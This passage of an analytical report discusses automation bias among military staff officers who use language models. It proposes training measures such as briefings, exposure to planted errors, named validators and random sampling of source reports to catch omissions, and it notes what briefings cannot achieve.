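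More time does not guarantee more checking. The physicians in Qazi's trial had about 12 minutes per case, and planted errors still lowered their scores. Staffs may also lose the extra time to faster schedules or smaller teams. Kahn and colleagues report that an Army corps using the Maven targeting system needed only 20 people to match a unit that had required more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Maven is not simply a language model, but similar staff cuts elsewhere would leave fewer people to notice a mistake. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI could speed up targeting beyond people's ability to verify it.

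The optimistic case is therefore strongest for planners who know the subject, have the sources at hand and have time for review before their deadline.

### What a training course could include

The experiments support some modest advice, but the evidence for each part differs in strength.

**Briefings should cover both commission and omission errors, with examples from staff work.** An officer makes a commission error by acting on a battalion location the model invented, and an omission error by overlooking a bridge report the model left out. A briefing takes little time or money, but the evidence that it works is fair only for commission errors in novices, and weak for omission errors and for professionals.

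Trainees should experience each kind of failure. An instructor could give them a model's summary with a false location, a missing report, a wrong travel time and a plan that needs more trucks than the unit has. Afterwards, the instructor should reveal every error and show where the correct information was, because trainees are unlikely to learn from errors they never discover.

The evidence is better for exposing trainees to failures than for only briefing them, but it comes from small, short experiments with engineering students. The students seemed to learn mainly about the function that had failed, so a course should cover other kinds of error as well as invented facts. Based on their wargames, Wilcox and Metcalf similarly advise planners to "break models in training".

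The examples will need frequent updates. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) set a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of public release. Trainees who have learned one model's typical mistakes may find that its successor makes different ones. Practice in tracing a statement to its source should stay useful for longer, though none of the experiments compared the two approaches.

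Making staff officers answerable for accuracy over speed may help. Students did better when they were accountable for accuracy but not when they were accountable for speed, and the evidence for professionals is weak. The Fort Polk captains recommend "named validators", with a particular person checking each type of document. Having validators note which source supports each important statement could keep them from approving documents unread.

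Such a rule would need support from senior leaders. The same January strategy states that "speed wins" and orders officials to measure how quickly and widely the department adopts AI. It does not mention automation bias, but it also calls for measures of AI's impact on missions, which could include the number of errors in finished staff products.

**Instructors should test officers with planted errors weeks after the briefing.** None of the experiments on briefings or failure exposure retested people after several weeks, so this recommendation is based on a gap in the evidence. Instructors could hide false statements and omissions in an exercise document without announcing the date. They should also count how many correct statements officers reject, because someone who distrusts everything would get a perfect score on the false ones.

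A staff college could easily turn this test into a proper experiment by randomly choosing half of a class to take the course before the test and giving it to the others afterwards. If officers responded as strongly to the course as Skitka's student crews did to theirs, and their results varied as much, a class of 58 would give about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A test with two-pilot crews would need twice as many people.

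Officers could also write down their own view before they consult the model, as Wilcox and Metcalf suggest. This might help, though it has less support. The experiment with trainee teachers supports it, but the multiple-choice questions were much simpler than a staff estimate.

### What a briefing should not be relied on to do

A briefing should not replace other safeguards. Briefed students still followed more than two in five wrong directives under unusually easy conditions. If a false location could lead to an attack on the wrong place, staff need an independent source for the location, however well trained they are. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that Pentagon strategy documents leave decisions with military leaders and authorised personnel, but a person with the final say can still be wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and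 Kinoshita, 2024) concludes from accidents with cars, aircraft and missile systems that having a human in the loop cannot prevent every error. It recommends clear standards for what users must understand, along with better design and organisational rules.

Commanders should not take attendance at a briefing as proof that an officer now checks a language model's output well. The officer may have learned to describe automation bias without changing any habits. Only a test with planted errors would show whether those habits have changed.

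A briefing can also make people distrust good information. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A course that shows only a model's failures could encourage the same mistake, so trainees should also see cases in which the model is right and their first impression is wrong.

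The task for which a briefing is least suitable is finding what a summary has left out. A staff could instead read a random sample of the original reports. Suppose that six facts are missing from a summary of 40 reports, each from a different report. An officer who reads eight reports chosen at random has about a 76% chance of opening at least one of those six:

1 − (34/40 × 33/39 × 32/38 × 31/37 × 30/36 × 29/35 × 28/34 × 27/33) ≈ 0.76

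At five minutes per report, reading the sample of eight takes 40 minutes, compared with three hours and 20 minutes for all 40. On average, an officer would find only about one of the six facts missing from the summary, and only if they noticed that the summary lacked it. Even one important omission would be a good reason to read the rest. If only one fact were missing, the sample would have a 20% chance of including it, so officers should still read the most important reports themselves.
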